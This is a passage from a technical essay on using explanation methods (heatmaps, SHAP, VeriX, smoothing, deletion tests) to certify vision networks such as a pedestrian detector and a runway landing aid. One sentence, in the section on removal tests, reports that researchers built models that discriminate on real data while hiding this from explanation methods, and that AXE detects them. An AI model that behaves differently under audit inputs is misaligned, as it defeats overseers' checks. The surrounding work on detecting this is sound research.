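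Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are much more optimistic. They want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They argue that test results show how well a model did in the tested conditions but not why, so they give little warning of where it will fail. Rare events are the most dangerous and the least represented in the data. A model that relies on the right mechanism is more likely to handle them than one that relies on a coincidence. Explanations could help engineers tell the two apart, and in this sense the paper describes explanation as analogous to structural inspection.

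Comparing heatmaps to ultrasound inspection is helpful mainly because of the differences. An engineer who inspects a wing spar with ultrasound knows roughly how long a crack the spar can tolerate, and other engineers have tried the equipment on parts with cracks of known length and recorded how many it found. A clean scan therefore means that a dangerous crack is unlikely. Engineers can't yet draw a similar conclusion from a clean heatmap, because nobody has defined how much reliance on approach lights is tolerable. The heatmap method would also need a similar trial first.

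Vinuesa and colleagues propose a framework in which engineers would compare explanations with physical laws and domain knowledge, study how explanations change in unfamiliar or extreme conditions, and treat inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain. Most of their technical examples come from fluid mechanics, where an explanation can conflict with an established law, such as the conservation of energy.

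It is harder to see how this would work for a camera, because no law of physics determines which pixels a pedestrian detector should use. Domain knowledge suggests the pedestrian's body, but engineers who accept heatmaps because they match that expectation are selecting for plausibility. Watching how heatmaps change has a similar weakness, because a network that always uses the lamps could produce very steady heatmaps. Inconsistent attributions may come from the explanation method rather than the network. SHAP software relies on random samples, so two runs on the same image can differ even when the network hasn't changed.

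The three researchers warn that explainability "can be illusory" and call for rigorous validation of explanations themselves. They don't work through a certification case, so although their paper gives a reason to develop validated explanations, it provides no evidence that today's heatmaps could support an approval.

### SMIRK, a safety case without explanations

Developers rarely publish complete safety cases for vision systems. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published one for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs", so the safety case cannot rely on explanations.

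SMIRK acts when a radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data by compressing that part of the image, reconstructing it, and measuring the difference. A large difference suggests that the object is unfamiliar, so SMIRK doesn't brake. Simple rules also reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

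The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of documentation, data and other evidence. Its top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements throughout the design domain. Four claims carry most of the argument:

- The safety requirements are right. The team held a workshop on hazards and identified two, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. Reviewers from the partner organisations then formally inspected the requirements.
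- The data are sufficient. The team specified what the images had to include, such as pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, generated them with scripts, and checked their statistics.
- The trained model meets numerical limits on new images. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images, with human figures that were absent from the training data.
- The complete system works in the simulated car. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, although it still hit the pedestrian in two that began at close range. It never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in the remaining 13.

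Test results are the main support for the last two claims, and the second network supports the further claim that SMIRK will stay safe in operation. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half the total area the two boxes cover. They chose this simple measure over more elaborate ones because it makes the argument easier for an assessor to follow, even though the assessor can't understand the network itself.

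An assessor can learn a lot this way. Without the check for unfamiliar objects, the detector produced 0.21 false positives per hundred images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1. The check reduced this to 0.015, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the share of misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. That was still below the limit of 7%, so the component passed.

Most of the extra misses involved one figure. The images for this test showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, with about 69,000 images of each. When the engineers added the check, misses rose from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the man. He accounts for more than nine tenths of the increase. The training images contained no construction workers, so the check may have treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues' log of erroneous behaviour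 discusses children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not him. (SMIRK did brake for him in all four of his driving scenarios.)

An explanation could have helped here. If a heatmap of the reconstruction error highlighted the man's jacket, the engineers could give him ordinary clothes in the simulator and see whether the misses disappeared. But they can see the problem in a table of errors for each type of pedestrian, without access to the network.

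The results also use a different limit from the requirements. The requirements allow the component to miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images. In the results, the limit is 3%, and the requirement is listed as met with a rate of 2.3%. Checking that evidence conforms to requirements may be limited, but it would catch this discrepancy, which an explanation of the network would not reveal.

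SMIRK's safety case contains every item AMLAS requires. Journal reviewers examined it, not a certification authority, and its developers insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its weakest part is probably the limited variety of images. The simulated world contains only what scripts put there, so the tests can't show how the detector would respond to a scarecrow or a roadside statue. A regulator would surely want more for a real car, but most of what is missing is data and testing on real roads.

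### Where a heatmap could enter the argument

Other projects have tried to include explanations in the safety case. KI Absicherung, a German research project led by Volkswagen that ran from 2019 to 2022, also worked on pedestrian detection. Its researchers started from known weaknesses of deep networks and looked for ways to measure and counter each one. They studied explanation methods, including the analysis of a network's internal concepts, as one of many possible sources of evidence. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project with trial applications in cars, trains and spacecraft, made explainability more central. It combined explanation methods with system designs in which other components supervise the network.

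Starting from specific weaknesses makes an explanation's purpose clearer, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. Borg and colleagues cite earlier work that treats that question as open.

Suppose SMIRK's developers suspected that the detector relied partly on the scenery, because the same green fields appear behind every pedestrian. They could extend the safety case as follows (the figures are invented):

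| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The detector finds pedestrians throughout the design domain |
| Supporting claim | It recognises them by their bodies, not by the scenery |
| Argument | If it relied on the scenery, the heatmaps would highlight the scenery |
| Evidence | In 950 of 1,000 test images, most of the attribution falls inside the pedestrian's outline |
| Added assumption | The heatmap method is faithful for this detector and these images |

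The evidence would be easy to collect, because the simulator records each pedestrian's exact outline. But without the added assumption, this evidence shows only that the heatmaps highlight pedestrians. The developers would need separate evidence for the assumption. For instance, they could train another detector to rely on the scenery and check that the heatmaps reveal this reliance. They would then have to argue that a method that works on the deliberately flawed detector also works on the real one.

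They could also test the supporting claim directly. A simulator makes it easy to place the same pedestrian in front of a forest, a barn and a grey wall and compare the miss rates. This test assumes that the chosen backgrounds include the ones that matter, but it doesn't depend on the heatmap method.

The heatmap is most useful when the developers don't know what to vary in the images. They might change the fields and the sky but never think of the pedestrian's shadow. If several heatmaps highlighted the shadow, the developers could remove it from the images and count how many pedestrians the model misses. The safety case could then cite that experiment and leave out the heatmaps.

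## Mathematical results on what explanations can guarantee

A safety case that cites heatmaps depends on the heatmap method being faithful to the network in question. A mathematical proof of faithfulness would be ideal support, because it would also cover images that nobody had thought to test. For some of the most popular methods, however, researchers have proved that no such guarantee exists without further assumptions about the network. Other researchers have designed explanations with proven guarantees, but those guarantees are narrow.

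### Completeness and linearity

The main negative result covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. The attributions of a complete method, like those of Integrated Gradients, add up to the change in score from the baseline to the image:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the landing aid scores 0.9 on a real image and 0.1 on a black one, the attributions have to share out exactly 0.8.

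For Integrated Gradients, completeness follows from the chain rule. Along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real image $x$, the score $f$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Adding up this rate along the line gives both the total change in the score and the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. This argument requires gradients to exist along the line. They don't if, for example, an image has two pixels, the score is the brightness of the brighter one, and the line runs from all black to all white. The two pixels are equal everywhere on that line, and the function has a kink wherever they are equal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, therefore treat Integrated Gradients as complete only for networks that are smooth enough. Most images and baselines meet this condition in practice.

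SHAP doesn't need gradients. When the segments of an image arrive one at a time, their effects take the score from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$, and the total is the same in every order. The average over all orders therefore has that total too. (SHAP software often uses many baseline images, and then $f(x')$ becomes their average score.)

Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, feature $i$ gets the same attribution as it would if $f_i$ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients satisfies this because the other terms have zero derivative with respect to $x_i$, and SHAP does because adding feature $i$ changes only $f_i$.

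Both properties sound like good bookkeeping, and people often cite them as reasons to trust these methods. But together they fix the attribution in such a model completely:

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

The attribution compares two points. It carries no information about what the model does between them, or just beyond the actual image.

### One attribution, several behaviours

Imagine that the landing aid's score depends on one feature, the brightness of the approach lights, which runs from 0 (off) to 1. The baseline is 0 and the lights in the actual image have brightness 0.6. Here are two possible networks:

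| Brightness of the lights | 0 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.6 (image) | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of network A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Score of network B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Both networks give 0.2 at the baseline and 0.5 at the image, so any complete method assigns the lights 0.3 in both cases. But slightly brighter lights raise A's score and lower B's. If the system needs a score of 0.45 to draw an outline, it stops outlining the runway with B when the lights' brightness rises from 0.6 to 0.7. A plain gradient would show the difference, because it is positive for A and negative for B.

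An attribution of zero is no more reliable. If a network's score is 0.5 both with the lights off and at their actual brightness, the lights get an attribution of zero, even if the score is falling steeply at the actual brightness.

One might reply that an assessor cares about lights that are off, not slightly brighter lights, and that 0.3 correctly describes the effect of switching them off. With one feature that's true. With two it can fail. Suppose the score depends on the lights and the white threshold markings, each either present or absent:

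| Network | Neither | One of the two | Both (the image) | SHAP attribution of each | Score with the lights off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Each adds something | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

SHAP divides the 0.6 equally between the lights and the markings because they play identical roles. The heatmaps would look the same, even though one of these networks works perfectly well at an unlit airfield and another doesn't detect the runway there at all.

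### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general theorem. They consider someone who looks at the attributions for one image and tries to decide which of two behaviours the network has near that image, such as rising or falling as the lights get brighter. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, for the least favourable network that has it. Sensitivity is the same probability for the second behaviour. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its attributions,

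$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss also achieves 1 (a half for each), and so does always giving the same answer. In this worst-case sense, reading the attributions is no better than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over some interval around its value in the image, and the baseline must include values outside that interval. A black baseline normally satisfies this. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Large enough networks of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, can do this.

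The proof constructs two networks that have the same attribution but behave differently inside the interval. In the first, the score has a chosen local behaviour there, for example falling. Outside the interval, the score follows a straight line whose slope is set so that the baseline score produces the desired attribution. The second network is built the same way, but with a rising score inside the interval. Anyone who sees only the attribution cannot distinguish the two networks, so any gain in specificity reduces sensitivity by at least as much.

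This theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as SHAP does, doesn't let anyone infer how the network behaves. Later papers have described it loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for example, present it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a given architecture can represent misleading networks, but training may rarely produce them. The theorem would not apply if a developer could prove that training on runway images yields only networks of some well-behaved kind, though nobody seems close to such a proof. It also doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, which lack the two properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

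Two kinds of evidence suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. One is a calculation for simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, where the coefficient $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the model's slope there for more than a quarter of these models. The attributions aren't pure noise here, but they are wrong far too often to support a safety argument.

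The other is a set of experiments in which researchers trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and small photographs of animals and vehicles). In 20 test images, they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the network's score changed. Then they used the attributions to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing. Gradients and LIME did no better on these images, though they sometimes did much better on tables of data such as credit records.

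The image experiments are limited evidence about heatmaps because they test whether attributions can rank very small effects. One pixel in a photograph hardly affects a good classifier. An assessor wants to know about whole regions, such as a row of lights, whose removal might change the score a great deal. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments don't test groups. Attributions for regions may still be informative for a typical runway network, but someone would have to show this by experiment.

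### Fixing the question first

The recommendation that Bilodeau and colleagues draw from their own result is to state precisely what one wants to know about the network and then find out by running it many times. They prove a guarantee for this too. Suppose the question is whether a feature matters at all when it varies over an interval of length $\delta$, where "matters" means that the score moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the interval. Suppose also that the score never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. Evaluate the network at $n$ random points in the interval and report that the feature matters if the score moves at any of them. This test never raises a false alarm about a feature with no effect, and it detects a feature that matters with probability

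$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

If the score moves by $\varepsilon$ at one point, it can't return to its old value immediately, so it also differs at nearby points in the interval, and a random point may be one of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five evaluations give a 92% probability of detecting the change. A network whose score can change a hundred times faster needs about 575 evaluations for a 90% probability.

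The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently. For a watermark of ten pixels on an X-ray, the researchers calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of the networks that are sensitive to it. At a hundred images a second, that takes just over three minutes, which is negligible in a certification project. A thousand independent pixels would require too many evaluations to be practical.

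The landing aid's engineers don't need to vary the pixels independently, though. They can treat the lights as one feature, render the same approach with the lights at twenty brightness levels, and look at the twenty resulting outlines. This test answers the question about the lights directly and distinguishes every network in the two tables above. But it can't identify the lights as a feature to test, and the theorem doesn't rule out using heatmaps for that.

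### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

More recently, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly related. A ranking is faithful if it matches the importance of the features in the trained model, stable if it stays the same when the developer retrains with a different random seed, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether attributions add up.

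Their example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. The two are correlated, so a model can predict almost equally well by relying mainly on either. If the model is retrained twenty times, SHAP may rank income highest in about half of the runs and the debt-to-income ratio highest in the rest.

The proof assumes that training can produce two good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must put them in the same order for both models. The ranking is then wrong about one of the models, so it isn't faithful. The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that both models can arise, which Caraker and his co-authors derive from symmetry. If the training procedure treats two features as interchangeable, it can produce a model that relies more on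 either one.

The fuller theory assumes that features fall into groups, with the same correlation between every pair in a group and none between groups. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and found the instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to average the importance scores over many trained models, at least 25 in their recommendation, and accept ties between interchangeable features. (They also write that Bilodeau and his co-authors proved that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", which is wrong, as SHAP shows. The slip doesn't affect their own theorem.)

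The theorem doesn't fit image pixels well, even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. It is about global importance, and a pixel has no fixed meaning across images, unlike a table column that always holds income. The pixel in row 112 and column 80 may show tarmac in one approach image and cloud in the next, so a ranking of pixels for the whole dataset wouldn't be useful. Correlations between pixels also fade with distance, so pixels don't form neat groups. The experiments that the paper lists deal mainly with tables, text and time series.

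The result fits better if the features are things people can name. Approach lights and threshold markings appear together in most of the landing aid's training images, so they are a little like income and the debt ratio. Two training runs might produce networks with equal test scores, one relying on the lights and the other on the markings.

For certification, this instability isn't a defect in the explanation, because the company freezes one network and asks for approval of that one. The assessor wants to know what that network relies on, even if its twin relies on something else. An average over 25 networks would not describe the specific one on the aircraft. The theorem matters when the company retrains. If it adds images from another airport to the training set, the old explanations are weak evidence about the new network, even if the test results are similar.

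### Explanations that come with a proof

Attributions give every pixel a score. A formally verified explanation is instead a set of pixels, with a proof that the network's answer can't change as long as those pixels keep their values and the rest vary only within a stated limit. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a system that computes such explanations for image networks.

Write $A$ for the pixels in the explanation and $B$ for the rest. Let $\hat{x}$ be any image that agrees with $x$ on $A$ and differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel of $B$. The explanation is valid if every such image satisfies

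$$|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)| \le \delta$$

For a classifier, $f$ is the predicted label and $\delta$ is 0, so the label has to stay the same. For a network that estimates a distance, $\delta$ is the error the user will tolerate. The condition covers infinitely many images, so running the network many times can't prove it. VeriX uses Marabou, a program that analyzes a network's equations and either proves that no image in the set changes the answer or returns one that does.

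The set of all pixels is always a valid explanation, so the hard part is to find a small one. VeriX goes through the pixels one by one:

1. It estimates how sensitive the score is to each pixel by altering that pixel alone, and orders the pixels from least to most sensitive.
2. It takes the next pixel and asks Marabou whether the answer can change when this pixel and all those already in $B$ vary by up to $\varepsilon$ while the rest stay fixed.
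3. If the answer can't change, the pixel joins $B$.
4. If it can, the pixel joins $A$, and VeriX keeps the image that Marabou found as a counterfactual.

In the researchers' example with nine pixels, the first three pass the check and are added to $B$. The fourth fails because some combination of changes to pixels 1 to 4 gives a different label. Pixels 5 and 8 also fail, while 6, 7 and 9 pass, so the explanation consists of pixels 4, 5 and 8. It is minimal in the sense that no single pixel can be removed from it, but checking the pixels in a different order could have produced a different and perhaps smaller set.

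The order of testing also affects interpretation. In the earlier example, either the lights or the markings are enough for the network's answer. If each is treated as one large pixel that can vary completely, whichever VeriX tests first passes the check, because the other is still fixed, and joins $B$. The other then fails and becomes the explanation. If that is the markings, an assessor may conclude that the lights are irrelevant, even though the network uses both. The proof is correct, but it shows what is sufficient for the answer, and people easily read it as an account of what the network uses.

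### Small networks, long running times

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and images from an aircraft taxiing. The taxiing network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, using a camera on the right wing. Its images are 27 × 54 pixels in shades of grey, and the network has two hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. These are very small networks by current standards, and the average time to explain one image was still considerable:

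| Images | Network | Change allowed per pixel | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 28 × 28 | Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 5% | 3 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 32 × 32 | Two convolutional layers of 4 filters, then 20 neurons | 0.5% | 14 minutes |
| Digits | Similar convolutional network | 3% | 83 minutes |
| Taxiing | Similar convolutional network | 3% | 2.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | Similar convolutional network | 3% | 3.6 hours |
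| Digits | About 51,000 ReLUs, approximate check | 3% | 31 minutes |
| Traffic signs | About 106,000 ReLUs, approximate check | 3% | 2.4 hours |

For comparison, LIME took less than ten seconds per image. VeriX could handle the larger networks in the last two rows only because the exact check was replaced with a quicker one that is sometimes inconclusive. When the check is inconclusive for a pixel, VeriX includes that pixel in the explanation, so the guarantee still holds but the explanation grows. On the small digit network, it grew from 181 pixels to 331, out of 784.

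In *VeriX*, the explanations for digits include black background pixels as well as the white strokes, because the network has to rule out other digits that would have strokes there. A heatmap confined to the strokes would have looked more sensible but missed the role of the background. For the taxiing network, the explanations include the centreline and a more distant line, which is reassuring. They also include an apparently empty patch at the bottom of the image, where the centreline would appear if the aircraft were elsewhere.

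The researchers also compare VeriX with Anchors, a method that looks for image segments that almost guarantee the model's answer. They kept each Anchors explanation fixed and replaced the rest of the image using other images from the dataset. Over a thousand such replacements per image, the label stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs, which shows that Anchors is unreliable. The same table lists 100% for VeriX, but that figure rests on its proof, which covers changes of at most 5% or 0.5% per pixel. Replacing the background is a far larger change, so the comparison doesn't show how VeriX would do in the same test.

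The size of $\varepsilon$ matters to an assessor because "irrelevant" pixels are irrelevant only for changes of that size. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.5% is about one level and 5% is about 13. If $\varepsilon$ is so small that no permitted change alters the answer, every pixel joins $B$ and the explanation is empty, as happened for one digit at 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is large, the explanation includes almost every pixel. Even if varying the brightness of approach lights by 5% has no effect on the answer, switching them off may still change it.

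Wu and colleagues suggest that 5% covers modest changes in brightness caused by the weather, so taxiing "will not be compromised". Their guarantee doesn't support this, because it requires the pixels in the explanation to keep exactly the same values, and a passing cloud darkens the whole image, including the centreline.

Computing time is the other obstacle. The number of checks grows with the number of pixels, and each exact check is an NP-complete problem, which no known algorithm can solve quickly in every case. An image 224 pixels square has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 traffic sign, and a network that can find runways in it would be much larger too. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, and reports smaller explanations in less time. It suggests running the checks in parallel to improve this further. That would help with the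 number of pixels, but it wouldn't make each check on a large network easy.

### Guarantees by smoothing

A kind of guarantee that takes less computation is possible if the developer is willing to change the network. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) begins with an image that a network classifies as a goldfish. SHAP selects the most important quarter of the image, and the network still classifies it as a goldfish when the rest is blacked out. Restoring a single extra patch changes the classification to "axolotl", so the explanation is of little value.

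An explanation is stable if restoring any further patches to the masked image, which shows only the selected patches, leaves the answer unchanged. With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are $2^{48}$ combinations of the remaining patches, roughly 280 trillion. That is too many to check, so two weaker properties limit the number of patches that change. Incremental stability with radius $r$ means that restoring up to $r$ patches to the masked image doesn't change the answer. Decremental stability with radius $r$ means that removing up to $r$ unselected patches from the full image doesn't change the answer.

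To prove these properties, they smooth the network. The smoothed network makes many copies of the image, keeps each patch in a copy with probability $\lambda$ and blacks it out otherwise, and averages the original network's scores over the copies. If $\lambda$ is 1/8, any given patch is visible in only an eighth of the copies. Removing it can therefore change the average score by at most 1/8, whatever the original network does with it. This limit leads to a formula for the radius:

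$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the smoothed scores of the two most likely labels, taken from the masked image for incremental stability and from the full image for decremental stability. If they are 0.85 and 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 1/8, then $r$ is 3.2, and the guarantee covers any three patches.

Averaging over all possible masks would be impossible, so the method chooses 64 masks together in a way that gives the exact average. It therefore works at a much larger scale than VeriX, on networks of realistic size, including a Vision Transformer and a ResNet50 on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

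Accuracy falls as $\lambda$ shrinks, especially for ResNet50. With $\lambda$ at 1/8, the network receives about 8 of the 64 patches in each copy, so a runway network could easily miss a distant runway that occupies one or two patches. The proven radius is also small, at most 4 patches at this setting, because scores lie between 0 and 1. This radius is probably very cautious, since explanations often withstood changes to as much as half of the image when the researchers searched for harmful changes in 250 images.

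The decremental guarantee is also a property of the smoothed network rather than of the explanation. Its formula uses only the scores for the full image, so it gives the same radius whether SHAP selected the patches or somebody picked them at random. The incremental guarantee does depend on the selection, but it shows only that the prediction from the selected patches stays the same when a few others are added, not that the network relies on those patches. For example, an explanation that selects the entire image is perfectly stable but doesn't identify which patches the network relies on.

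The guarantees apply only to the smoothed network. To use them for the landing aid, a company would have to install the smoothed network in the aircraft, run the original network 64 times for every frame, and repeat the performance tests.

### What an assessor could do with a proof

An assessor can check whether a formal explanation is correct, which she cannot do with any heatmap. If VeriX finds that changing certain pixels alters the network's answer, she can run the network on the altered image to confirm it. She could check a finding that no such change exists with a second verification program. The proof would apply only to the network given to the verifier, so the developer would still have to show that the version converted for the aircraft's hardware agrees with it closely enough.

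The proven statement is about one image and those very close to it. It doesn't cover the same runway one second later, when every edge has moved by a few pixels, or the same runway in rain, though the operational design domain includes both. A developer could compute explanations for a sample of 1,000 frames, which at 3.6 hours each would take one computer about 150 days. The assessor would still need a statistical argument to get from those proofs to the rest of the domain. Ordinary test results need the same kind of argument, but they also provide an error rate.

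A verifier may be more useful for answering a single precise question. The developer could fix every pixel outside the lights and check whether any values of the remaining pixels make the outline disappear. This takes one check per image, whereas building a whole explanation pixel by pixel takes thousands. A proof that no values do would be stronger than the experiment with twenty brightness levels, because it would cover every possible appearance of the lights in that image. On a large network, however, the verifier would probably find some pattern of coloured noise that makes the outline disappear, and that would reveal little about how the landing aid behaves at an airfield where the lights are off.

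## Tests that remove parts of the image

Formal proofs take too long for large networks, so researchers usually check heatmaps by experiment. The most common experiment is a removal test, which hides the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and records how quickly the network's score falls. The test works on ordinary networks and gives a single number, which could make it suitable for a certification standard, but the number depends heavily on how the tester hides the regions. Different versions of the test often rank different heatmaps as best.

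### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into regions, which can be single pixels or larger patches, and rank them by attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with a filling, such as black, and run the network on the altered image.
3. Replace the next region as well, run the network again, and continue until nothing of the original image is left.
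4. Plot the network's score against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area means the score fell early, which suggests that the heatmap put the important regions first. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the regions in the same order, so a large area is better. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, credit both tests to Petsiuk and colleagues and point out that the tests depend only on the order of the regions. A heatmap that gives the approach lights 0.9 and the runway 0.1 therefore gets the same result as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

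Suppose a daytime image from the landing aid has four patches, showing the sky, the runway, the approach lights and some grass. Heatmap A ranks them sky, runway, lights, grass. Heatmap B ranks them lights, runway, grass, sky. The network's score for "runway" might change as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Heatmap and filling | Original image | 1 patch removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed | Area |
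|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, black | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| B, black | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| A, blurred | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B, blurred | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The area is the average height of the curve. For A with black filling, the average heights between neighbouring points are 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.275. (The formula in *Learn to Rank* averages only the scores after each removal, which would give 0.175. With thousands of pixels the difference is negligible.)

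Heatmap A does better when the removed parts are filled with black, and heatmap B does better when they are blurred, although the network, the image and both heatmaps are the same. This happens because removal creates images unlike the training data. No training image shows a daytime approach with a black rectangle for a sky, so the score may collapse even if the network makes little use of the sky in ordinary images. Blurring, by contrast, leaves a lot of information behind. A blurred runway is still a pale strip on darker ground, and the score is still 0.5 when the whole image is blurred. A fall in the score therefore combines the effect of losing information with the effect of the filling, and heatmap A may have won only because it marks the patch where black filling lowers the score most.

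The filling can also favour one explanation method over another. For example, a deletion test that uses grey squares repeats much of occlusion's calculation. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that a test of this kind can reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly, and give that method a perfect score, if the alteration is chosen to match.

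Object detectors output boxes instead of one score per label, so the tester also needs a rule for scoring a changed box. Suppose SMIRK, the pedestrian detector with a published safety case, finds a pedestrian with confidence 0.9. A tester blacks out the legs, and the detector now draws a smaller box around the upper body with confidence 0.85. By the measure in SMIRK's safety case, the new box overlaps the old one by 45%. If the tester requires at least 50% overlap, as the safety case does, the score drops to 0. If she multiplies confidence by overlap, it drops to 0.38. Both rules are reasonable, but the legs look far more important under the first. The landing aid's outline of the runway needs a similar rule.

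### Less artificial ways to remove things

One remedy is to train a network on images that contain the filling. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked part of each image (say 30%), trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy means that the removed regions contained information that the new network couldn't get elsewhere. Under ROAR, several attribution methods performed about as badly as a random ranking, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026).

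ROAR requires a lot of computation, since comparing five heatmap methods at five levels of removal takes 25 training runs. More seriously for certification, it tests new networks instead of the one the company wants approved. Suppose the landing aid relies entirely on approach lights, and a faithful heatmap highlights them in every image. ROAR removes the lights and trains a new network, which learns to use the white threshold markings instead and does just as well. The heatmap then gets a poor result even though it correctly showed what the original network relied on. Another problem is that if a heatmap follows the runway's edges closely, removing the highlighted area leaves a black hole in the shape of a runway, which the new network can learn to recognise.

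ROAD, which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the filling less conspicuous by estimating the missing pixels from their neighbours and adding a little noise. It doesn't retrain the network, which saves computation and means that the test applies to the network being explained. However, a large hole still turns into a smooth smear that no camera would produce, and filling a small hole may restore what the tester wanted to remove. For example, if a heatmap selects only half the pixels of a lamp, the filling estimated from the other half will look like a lamp.

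Vision transformers allow another kind of removal. These networks cut an image into patches and use a step called attention to compute how much information each patch should take from every other patch. A tester can block the attention to a patch, so that nothing from it reaches the rest of the network and no filling is necessary. Poolpol and colleagues consider this the most principled option. It probably is for transformers, but it can remove only whole patches, and a network trained only on complete images may respond oddly when some patches are missing.

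Rawal and colleagues go further and argue that a test shouldn't depend on unrealistic inputs. One of their reasons is that researchers have deliberately built models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that explanation methods create. This misleads both the explanations and the tests that use similar inputs. Their alternative, AXE, never alters an input. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar in those features, and checks whether the model makes the same prediction for them. They report that AXE detected this kind of deception every time.

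Rawal and colleagues designed AXE for tables of data, and it wouldn't carry over easily to pixels, which have no fixed meaning. A more serious problem is that if the lights and the runway appear together in every real image, either one predicts the network's answer equally well, and a test that uses only real images can't tell which one the network relies on. Rawal and colleagues think explanations should not depend on how models behave outside the data, but an assessor needs to know what the network does when an airfield's lights are off, which may be outside the data. To find out, she needs altered images that resemble what the aircraft could encounter.

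### Evidence that the scores disagree

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues tested heatmap scores with the kind of reliability test psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire all measure the same trait. They found that the scores don't measure the same notion of faithfulness, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). More recent experiments give a better idea of how large the disagreements are and where they come from.

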